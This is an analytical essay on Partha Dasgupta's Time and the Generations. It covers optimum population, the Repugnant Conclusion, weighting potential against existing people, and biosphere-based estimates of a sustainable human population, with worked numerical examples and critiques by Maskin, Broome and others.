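# Partha Dasgupta's Time and the Generations: optimum population, future people and the limits of the biosphere

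## The book and the problem of optimum population

*Time and the Generations* (2019) is a book by the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta about how many people there should be, and how well they should live, given what the Earth can supply. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the opening pages Dasgupta lists philosophers' questions about having children: how far parents' responsibility to their existing children goes, whether having another child interferes with those children's rights, and whether anyone has a duty to have a child whose life would go well, or to avoid having one whose life would go badly. Most of the book is about the remaining question, the problem of optimum population, which is how to value possible populations so as to decide which would be best.

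Dasgupta first published on the problem of optimum population in 1969, in "On the Concept of Optimum Population". In *Lives and well-being* (1988) he argued that non-existence is not a state, so choosing how many people there will be differs in kind from choosing how a fixed group will fare. In *Population, consumption and resources* (1997) he traced the faults of the existing theories largely to a defective idea of personhood. His 2011 Arrow Lecture at Stanford grew into a working paper, *Birth and Death* (2016), and then into the long essay of the same title at the centre of the 2019 volume.

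Besides the essay, the book contains a memorial to Arrow, Arrow's own "Random Thoughts" on the essay, a foreword by Robert Solow, commentaries by Scott Barrett, Eric Maskin and Joseph Stiglitz, Dasgupta's response to them, and a 2017 paper on reproductive rights that he wrote with his daughter, the demographer Aisha Dasgupta. The essay has a part on foundations and a part on applications, and it moves through three models: a timeless world, a choice in two stages, and an indefinite succession of generations. The philosopher Philip Cafaro, in *What is the optimal human population?*, summarizes its optimum populations as ranging from half a billion to five billion people. Dasgupta's stated aim is to develop methods and "get a sense of the numbers involved, nothing more" (quoted in Harcourt (2020), *Unravelling the 'P' Word in Environment and Development*).

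### Well-being and the ranking of populations

Dasgupta uses a number, which he calls well-being, to measure how good a person's life is for that person, and writes it as a function U of the person's consumption. A life with well-being above zero is good for the person living it, and a life below zero is bad. The position of zero hardly matters when a policy affects the same people in every case, since adding 5 to everyone's well-being doesn't change how policies rank. But it matters a great deal when policies change how many people exist, because each extra person then adds another 5 to the total.

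Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of the well-being of everyone who lives, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a constant α from each person's well-being before adding up. For n people with mean well-being m, this gives n(m − α), the form set out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020). On this view, an extra person improves the world only if their well-being exceeds α.

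The rules can rank the same two populations differently. Suppose one population has ten people with well-being 10 each, and the other has sixty people with well-being 2 each. The larger population is better on the total view, with a total of 120 against 100, but worse on the average view, with an average of 2 against 10. With a critical level of 3, the ten people score 70 and the sixty score −60, even though each of the sixty has a life that is good for them.

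### The Genesis Problem

The Genesis Problem is Dasgupta's name for choosing a population size from outside the world, when nobody yet exists. Maskin, an economist and Nobel laureate, restates the model compactly (Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*). An outside observer who accepts Total Utilitarianism chooses N to maximise

N × U( A·F(K, N) / N ).

N is the number of people and K is the stock of natural resources. The production function F gives the output that N people can get from K, and A scales that output up or down. Doubling both people and resources doubles output, but adding people alone brings smaller and smaller gains. Everyone is identical and gets an equal share, so consumption per head is A·F(K, N)/N, and each person's well-being is U of that amount. U is concave, meaning that each further unit of consumption adds less well-being than the one before.

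An extra person contributes their own well-being, and also some output. They consume a full share, though, and with K fixed that share exceeds what they add to output, so everyone else gets slightly less. The optimum lies where the gain and the loss balance:

U(c) = U′(c) × (c − marginal product),

where c is consumption per head and U′(c) is the well-being that one more unit of it would bring. Economists know this as the Sidgwick–Meade rule, after the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the economist James Meade. The assumption of identical people is a large one. Stiglitz objects in his commentary, as Harcourt reports, that well-being cannot be assumed equal within a generation.

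A small example, which is an illustration and not the book's own, shows how the answer depends on U. Let total output be fixed at Y, so that an extra person produces nothing and N = Y/c. Let

U(c) = c₀^(1−η) − c^(1−η), with η greater than 1.

Well-being is zero at consumption c₀, and η measures how sharply the curve bends. The sum to be maximised is Y × U(c)/c, so the observer is looking for the living standard that yields the most well-being per unit of output. The rule above reduces to U(c) = c·U′(c). Since U′(c) = (η − 1)c^(−η), this becomes c₀^(1−η) = η·c^(1−η), and therefore

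c = c₀ × η^(1/(η−1)).

If Y = 100, c₀ = 1 and η = 2, a hundred people would each consume 1 and have zero well-being. Eighty people would each consume 1.25 and have well-being of 0.2, for a total of 16. Fifty people would each consume 2 and have well-being of 0.5, for a total of 25. Twenty-five people would each consume 4 and have well-being of 0.75, for a total of 18.75. Total well-being is highest with fifty people. This optimum changes with η as follows.

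| η | Optimum consumption | People, when Y = 100 and c₀ = 1 | Well-being as a share of the highest U can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × c₀ | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.73 × c₀ | 58 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.29 × c₀ | 77 | 90% |

As curvature increases, the optimum population grows and each person's consumption falls closer to c₀. At η = 10, consumption just above c₀ already provides nearly all the well-being that consumption can bring. Raising everyone's consumption from 1.29 to 2 would lift well-being per person from 0.90 to about 0.998 but require 27 fewer people. On the total view, that gain is far too small to make up for the smaller population.

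Whether these lives are "near zero", as they are usually described, depends on the measure. Their consumption is close to the zero point. Their well-being also shrinks towards zero as η rises, if the steepness of U at c₀ is held fixed (it equals c₀/η when that steepness is 1). But the last column shows that, as η rises, their well-being gets closer to the most that the same curve allows. At η = 10, a person of unlimited wealth has only about 11% more well-being than a person at the optimum.

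### The Repugnant Conclusion and the meaning of zero

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit named the worry about large populations the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any world of ten billion or more people whose lives are all excellent, there is a possible world with far more people that would be better, if nothing else differs, even though everyone in it has a life only just worth living. Parfit treated this as a reason to reject the total view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that Sidgwick had come close to acknowledging the implication a century earlier.

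Unlike the Genesis Problem, Parfit's case has no resource constraint. In the example above, no more than a hundred people can live at or above zero, so a vast population with almost no well-being is impossible, and the closest available outcome would not be best on the total view. Dasgupta therefore presents the Repugnant Conclusion as a version of a limiting case. In the abstract of the 2016 paper, he writes that the stronger the aversion to risk and inequality, the lower the optimum living standard, and that in the limit it tends to what Sidgwick called the "hedonistic zero".

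His reply to Parfit concerns that zero. In a passage that Maskin quotes, he says that once we have settled where it lies, we should acknowledge that "life for a person is good at any standard of living exceeding it". He adds that Sidgwick misinterpreted the hedonistic zero, and that this may explain why philosophers found the theory's apparent enthusiasm for births repugnant. Sidgwick measured agreeable consciousness, whereas Dasgupta measures well-being, which can be very different. A life with slightly more pleasant than unpleasant feeling might still be bad for the person if it is also sick, hungry and unfree. Harcourt mentions a passage in the book about half a billion people who are malnourished and prone to disease, living in conditions in which "you" would not want to create children. That suggests a zero well above bare survival. Anyone who imagines Parfit's huge population as wretched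 would then be imagining lives below zero, which the total view also counts as bad.

This is a good answer to one source of the repugnance. It differs from another reply, reported by Parfit (2016), that people recoil only because they cannot adequately imagine very large numbers. But much of the worry remains. Someone can accept that a life slightly above zero is good, picture it correctly, and still deny that any number of such lives makes up for the loss of ten billion excellent ones. Knowing that each life is good does not settle how to add up their value. Maskin calls Dasgupta's logic "unassailable", and he is right about the claim concerning what zero means, but many philosophers who reject the Repugnant Conclusion were objecting to the way the value of lives is added up.

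Maskin thinks Parfit has a valid point in one narrow setting, where the observer is a parent and the population is the parent's children. The label "Genesis" invites this reading because it suggests that God the Father is choosing. Parents want their children's lives to be really good, so such an observer would create only people whose lives would be above some critical level. This is surely right as a description of parents. It is weaker as an argument about which world is better, since a parent's hopes for a child are not evidence that adding a modestly good life makes the world worse. It does show how much the answer can depend on who is choosing, and Dasgupta uses that dependence when he turns to people who already exist.

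Maskin also questions whether U should be concave, though he directs this criticism more at the earlier literature than at Dasgupta. Economists usually justify a concave U by aversion to inequality or to risk. Maskin argues that aversion to inequality is a feature of how society combines different people's well-being, and the Genesis Problem simply adds their well-being together, so it cannot reflect such aversion. Aversion to risk affects the shape of the utility function economists use to describe a person's choices among gambles. That function need not measure how well the person's life goes, and the Genesis Problem contains no gambles.

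The optimum population depends heavily on how sharply U bends. In the example, the optimum living standard rises to about 2.72 times c₀ as η falls to 1. At η = ½, with the signs in U reversed so that it still increases with consumption, it is 4 times c₀. If U were a straight line, the total view would favour the smallest population possible, because each additional person would use up c₀ of consumption before enjoying any well-being. The tendency towards large, poor populations therefore comes from adding up well-being across people when U bends sharply. Maskin allows that U may be concave for other reasons, and it seems likely that a first meal does more for a life than a tenth, but it is much harder to say how sharply U bends.

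### Average and critical-level views

Dasgupta had already judged the average view more vulnerable than the classical total view in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Genesis Problem* (2001), a chapter of an earlier book, although it looks like the obvious alternative. In the Genesis Problem, with K fixed and F concave throughout, every extra person lowers output per head. Average well-being therefore always rises as the population shrinks, and the recommended population under the average view is zero. Maskin agrees that this is absurd.

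Maskin points out, though, that the absurdity depends on the shape of F. Very small populations are unproductive because they cannot divide labour. More people allow more specialisation, as Adam Smith described, so output per head should rise until natural resources become scarce. On the average view, the optimum population is the one at which output per head peaks. For illustration (the numbers are not Maskin's), let output per head be 12N − N², with N in millions. The optimum on the average view is then 6 million people consuming 36 each. On the total view, with η = 2 and a zero point of c₀ = 16, it is 8 million people consuming 32 each. Both are sensible populations. Maskin does not think this changes any of Dasgupta's conclusions, since F eventually turns concave, but it does remove the quickest argument against the average view.

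Dasgupta is less sympathetic to the critical-level view. The abstract for his January 2016 lecture (Oxford Martin School's *'Birth and Death' with Sir Partha Dasgupta*) describes it as having "intractable problems". One difficulty is that, on his account, zero already marks the point at which a life becomes good for the person living it, so a higher threshold means counting some good lives as making the world worse. Within the Genesis Problem, a critical level works exactly like a higher zero. In the example with η = 2, a critical level of 0.25 raises optimum consumption from 2 to 2.67 and cuts the population from 50 to 37 or 38. Someone who likes that result might do better to say that c₀ was too low.

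Outside the Genesis Problem, the critical level produces stranger rankings. If it is 3, adding a hundred people at well-being 2 scores −100, while adding one person in misery at −10 scores −13, so adding the miserable life ranks higher. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, note that a small population can also rank above a much larger one that is better off, if both live below the critical level. With the same level of 3, ten people at 1 score −20 and a thousand people at 2 score −1,000. Raising the critical level makes the lives just above it more comfortable, but it also widens the range of good lives that lower a population's score. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard Axioms in Population Economics* (2025) therefore describes a high critical level as a double-edged sword.

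### Whether the rival views escape

Spears and Budolfson, who work on population and climate policy, go further and argue that the Repugnant Conclusion is not peculiar to the total view. They quote Dasgupta's 2016 remark that it is time to "retire" the conclusion from population ethics, and they offer a theorem in support.

Spears and Budolfson point out that standard definitions of the repugnant conclusion compare two complete worlds with nobody in common. Real choices always leave some people unaffected, at the very least the dead, so they include the same unaffected group in both options. On their definition, a theory implies a repugnant conclusion if, for some such group, it favours adding a large number of barely positive lives over adding any given number of excellent ones.

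On this definition the average view fails as well. They give a case with ten unaffected people at −10. One option adds ten people at 9, and the other adds ten thousand people at one millionth. The first gives an average of −0.5 and the second about −0.01, so the average view selects the ten thousand barely positive lives. The totals are −10 and −99.99, so the total view selects the ten excellent lives. The average view can also fail when the unaffected people have positive lives. Suppose they are an enormous group whose level is positive but even lower than that of the barely good lives on offer. Adding a few excellent lives then hardly changes the average, while adding a large enough number of barely good ones raises it more.

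The theorem covers total, average and several intermediate views. It also holds for a harsher version of the repugnant conclusion, in which many terrible lives accompany the barely good ones. It does not cover critical-level views, because they can rank a small, worse-off population above a large, better-off one. To include these views, the authors widen the definition again so that it counts tiny benefits to people who exist anyway as well as barely good lives. Under this definition, every ordering that they know economists to have defended has some repugnant implication.

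How much this helps Dasgupta depends on whether the widened cases are as bad as Parfit's. Spears and Budolfson say that an unaffected group is irrelevant to whatever made the choice repugnant. A defender of averaging could answer that in Parfit's case a whole excellent world is lost, whereas in theirs nearly everyone would have a poor life whichever option was taken. That answer has some force, but it makes the value of creating new lives depend on the welfare of distant strangers or the dead. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that "minimalist" views, on which nothing positive can offset suffering, avoid the harsher version altogether. But these views reject the idea that a good life adds value to the world, which most people in this debate would be unwilling to give up. In a 2021 joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion*, twenty-nine economists and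 philosophers, including Spears and Budolfson, agreed that a theory of population need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate.

The unaffected group also matters to Dasgupta because he had already dismissed choices made in an empty world as "the wrong problem", in a 2005 article that Spears and Budolfson cite. He wrote there that this Genesis Problem may have been God's but is not ours, because "We are here".

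## Why possible people count for less than existing people

Dasgupta distinguishes potential people, whose existence depends on the decision being made, from future people, who will exist whatever anyone decides. His view, Generation-Relative Utilitarianism, is that people alive now may give some weight to the well-being of potential people, but less than to the well-being of people who already exist. He draws this conclusion from the fact that we already exist.

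### Replacement and Sleeping Beauty

The argument starts from a case that Dasgupta calls Replacement, which Beard and Kaczmarek describe in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Someone will soon die unless we step in. We can save this person, who will then live for 50 more happy years, or let them die and create a new person, who will certainly have 50 equally happy years. Both options produce the same amount of well-being, so the total view is indifferent between them. But many people feel a stronger reason to save the person who is already alive. Saving that person clearly benefits them, while if the new person never exists, nobody has missed out.

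The book's section "A Problem Like Sleeping Beauty" works through several variations of the case. In a simple version, a woman in a dreamless sleep will never wake without help. She currently has no experiences, just like someone who has not been conceived, and a new person's future could match hers year for year. If only future experiences mattered, waking her and replacing her with a new person would be equally good. Anyone who would rather wake her thinks it matters that she is already a person with a life under way. Dasgupta describes this as adding a "relatively mild notion of person-hood" to a theory otherwise based only on well-being.

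The intuition against letting someone die to make room for a new person is strong, but it doesn't fully support the theory. Our reaction might come from a duty to rescue, or from the badness of cutting short someone's plans. In Dasgupta's models, new people reduce existing people's consumption but don't cause their deaths. Someone could therefore reject such a replacement and still think a slightly lower living standard is justified if it lets a new person have a good life.

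The case also doesn't show how large the discount is. We could test this by lengthening the newcomer's life. If we would still save the existing person's 50 years when the newcomer would get 100 equally happy ones, we are giving potential well-being less than half the weight of actual well-being. Most people's intuitions probably aren't precise enough to settle the figure.

### Favouring one's own standpoint

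A total utilitarian could dismiss the reaction to Replacement as bias, so Dasgupta also needs a reason why partiality might be legitimate. He draws on three philosophers who resisted Sidgwick's demand that we judge from "the point of view of the universe". Bernard Williams argued that people cannot be expected to give up the commitments that shape their lives whenever doing so would increase total well-being. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), defended reasons that apply to a person because of that person's own projects and relationships. Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), proposed an agent-centred prerogative, a rule that allows each agent to give their own interests a certain multiple of the weight they give to other people's. Agents may therefore decline to bring about the best outcome when it would require too great a sacrifice from them.

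Dasgupta's adaptation is narrower, because existing people give one another full weight and only potential people get less. It also runs in only one direction, since two strangers can each favour themselves over the other, but a potential person cannot favour themselves over an existing one. In his 1997 paper, Dasgupta made a related point against theories that base ethics on a contract: potential people, unlike future people, cannot be parties to one.

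Maskin finds the approach convincing. He agrees that when several generations are involved, the people now alive should do the judging, rather than an outside observer, and he thinks there is a strong case for them to give less weight to people not yet alive. *Optimum Population, Global Inequality, and Environmental Constraints* argues more practically that an ethics written for an "objective social planner" is of little use to the people whose decisions shape the population.

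Every decision-maker has a standpoint, but that doesn't show that the goodness of outcomes depends on it. A judge has a standpoint too, and we still expect her to be impartial. Scheffler himself kept a single impartial ranking of outcomes, but held that people are permitted not to pursue the best one. Dasgupta instead puts partiality into the ranking, which causes most of his difficulties.

### The two-stage model

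In the first stage, N₀ people exist and decide how many others, N₁, to create. In the second, everyone shares the output equally. With production as in the Genesis Problem, the existing people choose N₁ to maximise

(N₀ + θN₁) × U( A·F(K, N₀ + N₁) / (N₀ + N₁) ).

The weight on potential people, θ, lies between 0 and 1, and θ = 1 gives the total view. When θ is below 1, potential people count for less in the decision whether to create them, but they get a full share once they exist. Similarly, decent parents may hesitate over having a third child without planning to feed that child less than the others.

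As an illustration, take the earlier Genesis example with output of 100 and U(c) = 1 − 1/c, but let 20 people exist already. If the final population is N, each person consumes 100/N and has well-being of 1 − N/100, so every extra person lowers everyone else's well-being by 0.01. The sum to be maximised is

(20 + θ(N − 20)) × (1 − N/100),

and it peaks at N = 60 − 10/θ, as long as that is at least 20.

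| Weight θ | Final population | Consumption each | Well-being each | Total well-being, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 24 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 3.33 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 1/4 | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 16 |

At θ = ½, the original 20 people stop at a population of 40 because a 41st person would cause slightly more loss than gain. That person would have well-being of 0.59, which counts as 0.295. They would also reduce everyone else's well-being by 0.01, which counts as a loss of 0.20 for the 20 original people and 0.10 for the 20 newcomers, or 0.30 in total. At θ = ¼, even the first newcomer would cause more loss than gain, so the original 20 add no one.

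Halving the weight on potential people raises everyone's consumption by a quarter and reduces unweighted total well-being by only 4%. A moderate discount therefore does little harm even by the total view's standard, but cutting the weight to a quarter (θ = ¼) removes more than a third of the total.

The result also depends on how many people exist at the start. If there were only two, a weight θ of one half would give a final population of 49. If there were none, as in the Genesis Problem, θ would multiply the whole sum and so would not change the result.

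The formula has an unattractive consequence if we apply it to bad lives, though these never arise at the model's optimum. Suppose a couple would gain 6 in well-being from having a child whose own well-being would be −10. At half weight the child's misery counts as −5, so having the child raises the weighted sum by 1. Few people would accept that this justifies having the child. Dasgupta could restrict the discount to good lives, and Replacement doesn't support a wider one, but he would need a separate argument for the restriction.

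Cafaro reads the theory as a compromise between average and total utilitarianism. With fixed output, the population it recommends does fall between theirs, since the total view calls for 50 people and the average view would add nobody to the original 20. Philosophers usually call such compromises variable value theories. On these theories, an extra good life adds less value the more people there are, so they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

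The label "variable value theory" fits Dasgupta's view poorly. Such a theory gives a world of forty people with well-being of 0.6 each the same value no matter who evaluates it. On Dasgupta's view with θ = ½, that world scores 24 if all forty people already exist, but 18 if only twenty do, because the other twenty get half weight. The weights depend on who is judging and do not change with population size.

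### Does the theory give a consistent ranking?

Those two scores illustrate the main objection to the theory. If θ = ¼, the original twenty people score staying as they are at 16 and growing to forty at 15, so they stay as they are. If all forty already existed, they would score their own world at 24 and the world of twenty at 16. The ranking reverses even though neither world has changed. Critics conclude that the theory is incoherent because it gives no single "better than" relation between states of affairs.

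Dasgupta argued in 1988 that we should not expect an overall ethical ordering when the size of future generations is itself a choice. In 2016 he directly answered the charge that his theory is incoherent. He replied that the incoherence would arise only if we evaluated states of affairs "from nowhere", and that it is essential to his theory that we always evaluate them from some particular state. The abstract of his lecture that year makes the same reply in terms of domains. The population making the comparison changes as people come into existence, so Dasgupta concludes that the apparent intransitivity is illusory.

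This is logically sound, because "better from the standpoint of the twenty" and "better from the standpoint of the forty" are different relations, and each can be consistent. But people who have to act also need to know which standpoint they should use. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, raised this question as an objection to an earlier version of the theory, which Dasgupta had set out most fully in 1994.

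### Broome's family

Broome, a philosopher who also works in economics, imagines a couple with one child who are wondering whether to have another. The second-to-last column below adds up well-being from the existing family's standpoint, with a weight of 0.2 on the second child. The last column counts all four people equally.

| Option | Parents | First child | Second child | Score for the existing three | Score for all four |
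|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second child | 4, 4 | 5 | none | 13 | does not apply |
| Second child, unequal shares | 4, 4 | 6 | 1 | 14.2 | 15 |
| Second child, equal shares | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 12.8 | 16 |

Many people think that adding a person with a good life is neutral in itself, so we should compare two options only by how good they are for the people who exist in both. Broome shows that this makes the ranking circular when a family of three considers having a second child. For the three existing people, having the child and sharing unequally is better than not having the child, which is better than having the child and sharing equally. But four people exist under either division, and for them equal shares are better than unequal ones.

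Dasgupta rejects the idea that creating people is neutral, but his 1994 theory avoids the circular ranking. As Broome reconstructs it, the decision has two steps. The family first finds the best option for each possible population separately, counting all its members equally. This eliminates unequal shares, because 16 exceeds 15. The existing family then compares the remaining options using its own weights, and decides against a second child because 13 exceeds 12.8. (If it gave the child any weight above a quarter, it would have the child and share equally.) Broome grants that the procedure is attractive. It gives a definite answer where intuitions are unclear.

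The procedure breaks down, however, if the second child would be a different person under unequal shares than under equal shares. The two options then have different populations, so the family never compares them in the first step, and unequal shares go on to win with a score of 14.2. But surely it shouldn't matter which potential child would be the deprived one. The case is realistic, since conceiving a month later normally produces a different child. Broome suggests grouping the options by the number of people instead of their identities. This solves the problem but undermines Dasgupta's rationale for the weights, which is that the members of a community, such as a family, have special claims on one another. A community is made up of particular people, and options grouped by number can contain different people.

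The appeal to community is weak because an outsider who wants to join a community has an interest in getting in, which its members' interests may outweigh, whereas a child who is never conceived has no such interest. Dasgupta accepted this in 1994, saying that new people are worth adding because "good lives are part of the good" and not because being born serves their interests. Broome replies that special claims among existing people then cannot explain why new lives should count for less, since the reason for creating them does not depend on anyone's claims.

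Broome, who calls the idea of relative betterness "mysterious", also questions what the family's ranking is for. Unequal shares score highest by the family's own weights, but if the family does have a second child, it clearly ought to choose equal shares. Broome thinks Dasgupta would agree, though in 1988 Dasgupta had left open whether parents could defend a binding commitment made before the child exists. The ranking therefore doesn't settle what the family ought to do. It doesn't measure the family's interests either, because it gives some weight to the potential child.

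The two-stage model in the book has the same gap. In the numerical example with θ = ½, the original twenty people create twenty more and everyone consumes 2.5, which gives the original twenty a weighted sum of 18. If they could fix the shares in advance, they could raise that sum to 18.3 by taking about 2.93 each and leaving 2.07 for each newcomer. The model rightly rules this out, but equal sharing reflects the standpoint of all forty people, while the decision to stop at forty reflects the standpoint of the original twenty. The claim that we always judge from somewhere doesn't explain why the population size should be decided from one standpoint and the shares from the other.

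Dasgupta could explain the lower weight by saying that people who exist can complain about getting a smaller share, whereas people who are never created cannot complain about anything. That seems a better foundation than community. But it doesn't explain why θ should be above zero, since a potential person has no complaint if we give their well-being no weight. To explain that, he would have to say that good lives are worth having in the world whether or not anyone has a claim to one. The theory would then combine two different kinds of reason, with θ setting their relative weight, and neither kind determines what θ should be.

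The best plan can also change while it is being carried out. Suppose that ten of the twenty planned newcomers have arrived, and the thirty people who now exist reconsider. The ten new arrivals now count fully, so further births are harder to justify than before. With θ still at ½, the best final population falls from 40 to 35, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their values. This is not a contradiction, but a group that foresees it has reason to distrust its own plan.

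### One person or a whole generation

By the time of the 2019 book, Dasgupta was relying on Scheffler's prerogative, which avoids part of Broome's criticism. A prerogative protects people from having to sacrifice too much for the general good, so it doesn't require potential people to have rival interests. But Scheffler gave it to individuals, and in Dasgupta's model people favour their entire generation. Maskin suggests a purer version, in which a single existing person counts herself fully and gives the weight θ to everyone else, whether existing or potential. She maximises

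(1 + θ(N₀ − 1 + N₁)) × U(c),

where c is again the equal share. Since existing people are identical, they all reach the same answer.

In the example, that answer is very different from Dasgupta's. At θ = ½, the individual is indifferent between final populations of 49 and 50, and even at θ = ¼ she wants 48 or 49. These are close to the total view's 50 because she gives extra weight only to her own small loss, and discounts the losses of the other nineteen existing people by the same factor as the newcomers' gains. Dasgupta's smaller populations therefore depend on existing people giving one another full weight, and very little on each person's preference for herself. Maskin doesn't propose replacing Dasgupta's formula with his own, but the comparison suggests that Scheffler's prerogative is the wrong justification for Dasgupta's.

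Replacement is a better case because it distinguishes between existing and potential people, as the formula does. But a bystander with nothing at stake would also save the dying person rather than create a new one. If so, the case supports favouring existing people no matter who is judging, and the appeal to agents' special concern for themselves adds little.

In Maskin's version, each person gives more weight to their own children than to other people's. He argues that, in the model with many generations, the population will therefore be larger than in Dasgupta's model if families decide separately how many children to have. This is because each family gives less weight to the burdens its children place on everyone else, a neglected effect that economists call an externality.

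In the earlier example, with forty people alive and θ = ½, the original twenty, deciding together, count the loss from adding a 41st person as 0.30 and decide against it. A couple that gave full weight to its own two members and a tenth to the other thirty-eight would count the loss as only 0.058. That is far less than the value of a good life for their child, even at half weight, so they would have the child. Other couples would reason the same way, and all would end up with a lower living standard than they would have chosen together.

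## The biosphere and the estimates of a sustainable population

In the examples so far, output was fixed and people only had to decide how many would share it. In the applied half of "Birth and Death", Dasgupta asks how much output the Earth can support year after year. He treats the biosphere as a renewable resource, like a fishery, that grows back if people take little from it and shrinks if they take too much.

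### A stock that regenerates

Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett (2021), in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, give a compact version of the model. S is the stock of living systems, G(S) is what the stock regenerates in a year, and R is what humanity takes from it, including the use of soil, water and air to absorb waste. The stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = G(S) − R.

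The biosphere's regeneration rate, G, rises with its stock, S, when the stock is small and falls when it is large, as in a fishery so crowded that the fish stop multiplying. The ecological footprint, R, equals Ny/α, where N is population, y is income per head, and α is the efficiency with which the economy turns nature's goods and services into output. When Ny/α exceeds G(S), the stock shrinks. *Time and the Generations* calls this the Impact Inequality.

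Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not theirs, that a stock S regenerates by G(S) = 0.2 × S × (1 − S/100) a year. A stock of 50 regenerates 5 a year, the maximum, so people can harvest 5 a year indefinitely. If they harvest 8 a year instead, 60% too much, the stock falls by 3 in the first year. After five years it regenerates only about 4.5 a year, so people who cut back then have to cut back further than if they had done so at the start. If they never cut back, the stock runs out in the thirteenth year.

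Open access gives people a reason to run down a stock they depend on. Suppose a hundred boat owners share a fishery, and an extra catch worth 1 today destroys future catches worth 2. The owner who takes it gains 1 and bears only a hundredth of the loss, or 0.02. Every owner has the same incentive, so they all overfish and end up worse off. Markets add to the problem because forest owners can sell timber but are rarely paid for flood control, which leaves them little reason to keep the trees standing. Dasgupta and colleagues cite estimates that between 1992 and 2014 the world's produced capital per head doubled while its natural capital per head fell by nearly 40%. Governments also spend some 4 to 6 trillion dollars a year subsidising the exploitation of nature, so nature has a negative price, as Dasgupta (2024) puts it in *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?*

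### From seventy trillion dollars to 3.5 billion people

The simplest estimate in the book comes from the paper with his daughter, Dasgupta and Dasgupta (2017), *Socially Embedded Preferences, Environmental Externalities, and Reproductive Rights*. Cafaro reports the steps. World output was about $110 trillion a year, and the Global Footprint Network, a research organisation, put humanity's footprint 60% above the sustainable level. Dividing 110 by 1.6 gives 69, so the authors take roughly $70 trillion as sustainable. Then

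$70 trillion / $20,000 per person = 3.5 billion people.

At $10,000 per person the answer is 7 billion.

The $20,000 figure comes from happiness surveys. In rich countries, income above that level has no statistical relationship with how happy people say they are. That was also the average income of high-income countries in the early 1980s, when their people were about as happy as they are today. But the surveys don't show that $20,000 is the best standard to aim for, or that a life on $10,000 is a poor one. The 3.5 billion is the largest population that could live at this chosen standard, which is different from an optimum population.

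Under the total view, the best living standard in the earlier example with fixed output and η = 2 was twice the zero point. By that rule, $20,000 is optimal only if lives on less than $10,000 a year are not worth living. If the zero point is $2,000, the optimum is to divide the same $70 trillion among 17.5 billion people, with $4,000 each.

The range of 0.5 to 5 billion that Cafaro takes from "Birth and Death" describes optimum populations under Generation-Relative Utilitarianism. Pfeiffer and Šteko (2022), in their review *Partha Dasgupta: Time and the Generations*, explain that the range depends mainly on the minimum level of consumption and the weight given to potential people (μ in the book). Dasgupta tries weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and small changes in the weight greatly change the optimum population. Solow asks in the foreword whether these weights are too low. Dasgupta concedes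 in his response that he worked backwards to them from population numbers, so the range is poor evidence that the best population is small.

Pfeiffer and Šteko still think such low weights may be reasonable. They cite a study of how people trade lives saved now against lives saved a century from now. The rate of exchange ranged from about 45 to below 1, depending on how the researcher asked. But the study compares saving people at different times, so it doesn't address whether people come to exist, which is what μ concerns.

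A later paper by the Dasguptas, "Population Overshoot", lowers the figure to 1.8 billion. According to Cafaro, it does so by measuring each person's impact by average production instead of average consumption. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) estimates 2.5 billion at current levels of resource consumption, with an absolute maximum of around 12 billion, as ScienceAlert reports in *Earth's Population Has Surpassed The Planet's Capacity, Study Finds*. This study is only partly an independent check on Dasgupta, because Aisha Dasgupta and Mathis Wackernagel, a founder of the footprint method, are among its co-authors, according to Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026).

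### Whether output and footprint move together

The 2017 estimate assumes that the footprint rises and falls in proportion to output, however many people produce it. Dasgupta and colleagues revise it to allow for the fact that people work as well as consume. They use

Q = K^½ × (φN)^½,

where Q is output, K combines natural and produced capital, and φ is the share of people who work. They fit this to the world of 2019, with 7.8 billion people producing $120 trillion. They assume a footprint 1.5 times the sustainable level, divide K by 1.5, and look for the population at which income per head is $20,000. They report 3.3 billion, though their stated inputs give nearer 3.1 billion. A population of 9 billion could have $11,840 each.

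The second result conflicts with the authors' Impact Inequality. Nine billion people at $11,840 each would produce about $107 trillion. The authors say they hold α at today's value, but at that value, producing $107 trillion would demand about a third more than the biosphere can regenerate. In their production function, extra workers produce more output from the same K without adding to the footprint, which amounts to a rise in α.

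They also report a third relationship, fitted to 136 countries. The footprint per head is about 0.97 × y^0.41, where y is income in thousands of dollars, so doubling income raises the footprint by only about a third. The table compares what each relationship implies for a lower living standard. Its last row starts from an assumed 3.5 billion, so only the change between columns is meaningful.

| Rule | People at $20,000 | People at $10,000 |
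|---|---|---|
| Footprint proportional to output | 3.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Fixed K, with output rising as people work | 3.1 billion | about 12 billion |
| Footprint curve across countries | 3.5 billion | 4.7 billion |

Halving the living standard makes room for a third more people, twice as many or four times as many, depending on the rule. Using these estimates to choose between a larger population and a higher living standard requires knowing which rule is right, and the evidence doesn't settle that. The curve compares rich and poor countries at one time, so it may not predict well what would happen if the whole world became richer or poorer.

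Because the curve flattens as income rises, moving money from rich to poor increases the total footprint. Two people with incomes of $5,000 and $35,000 have a combined footprint about 9% smaller than two people with $20,000 each. Dasgupta and colleagues call this finding depressing. But they also say that the sustainable population would be smaller than 3.3 billion if inequality persisted, and Dasgupta repeats this in 2024. If they mean the population that could have an average income of $20,000, their curve implies that inequality would make it larger.

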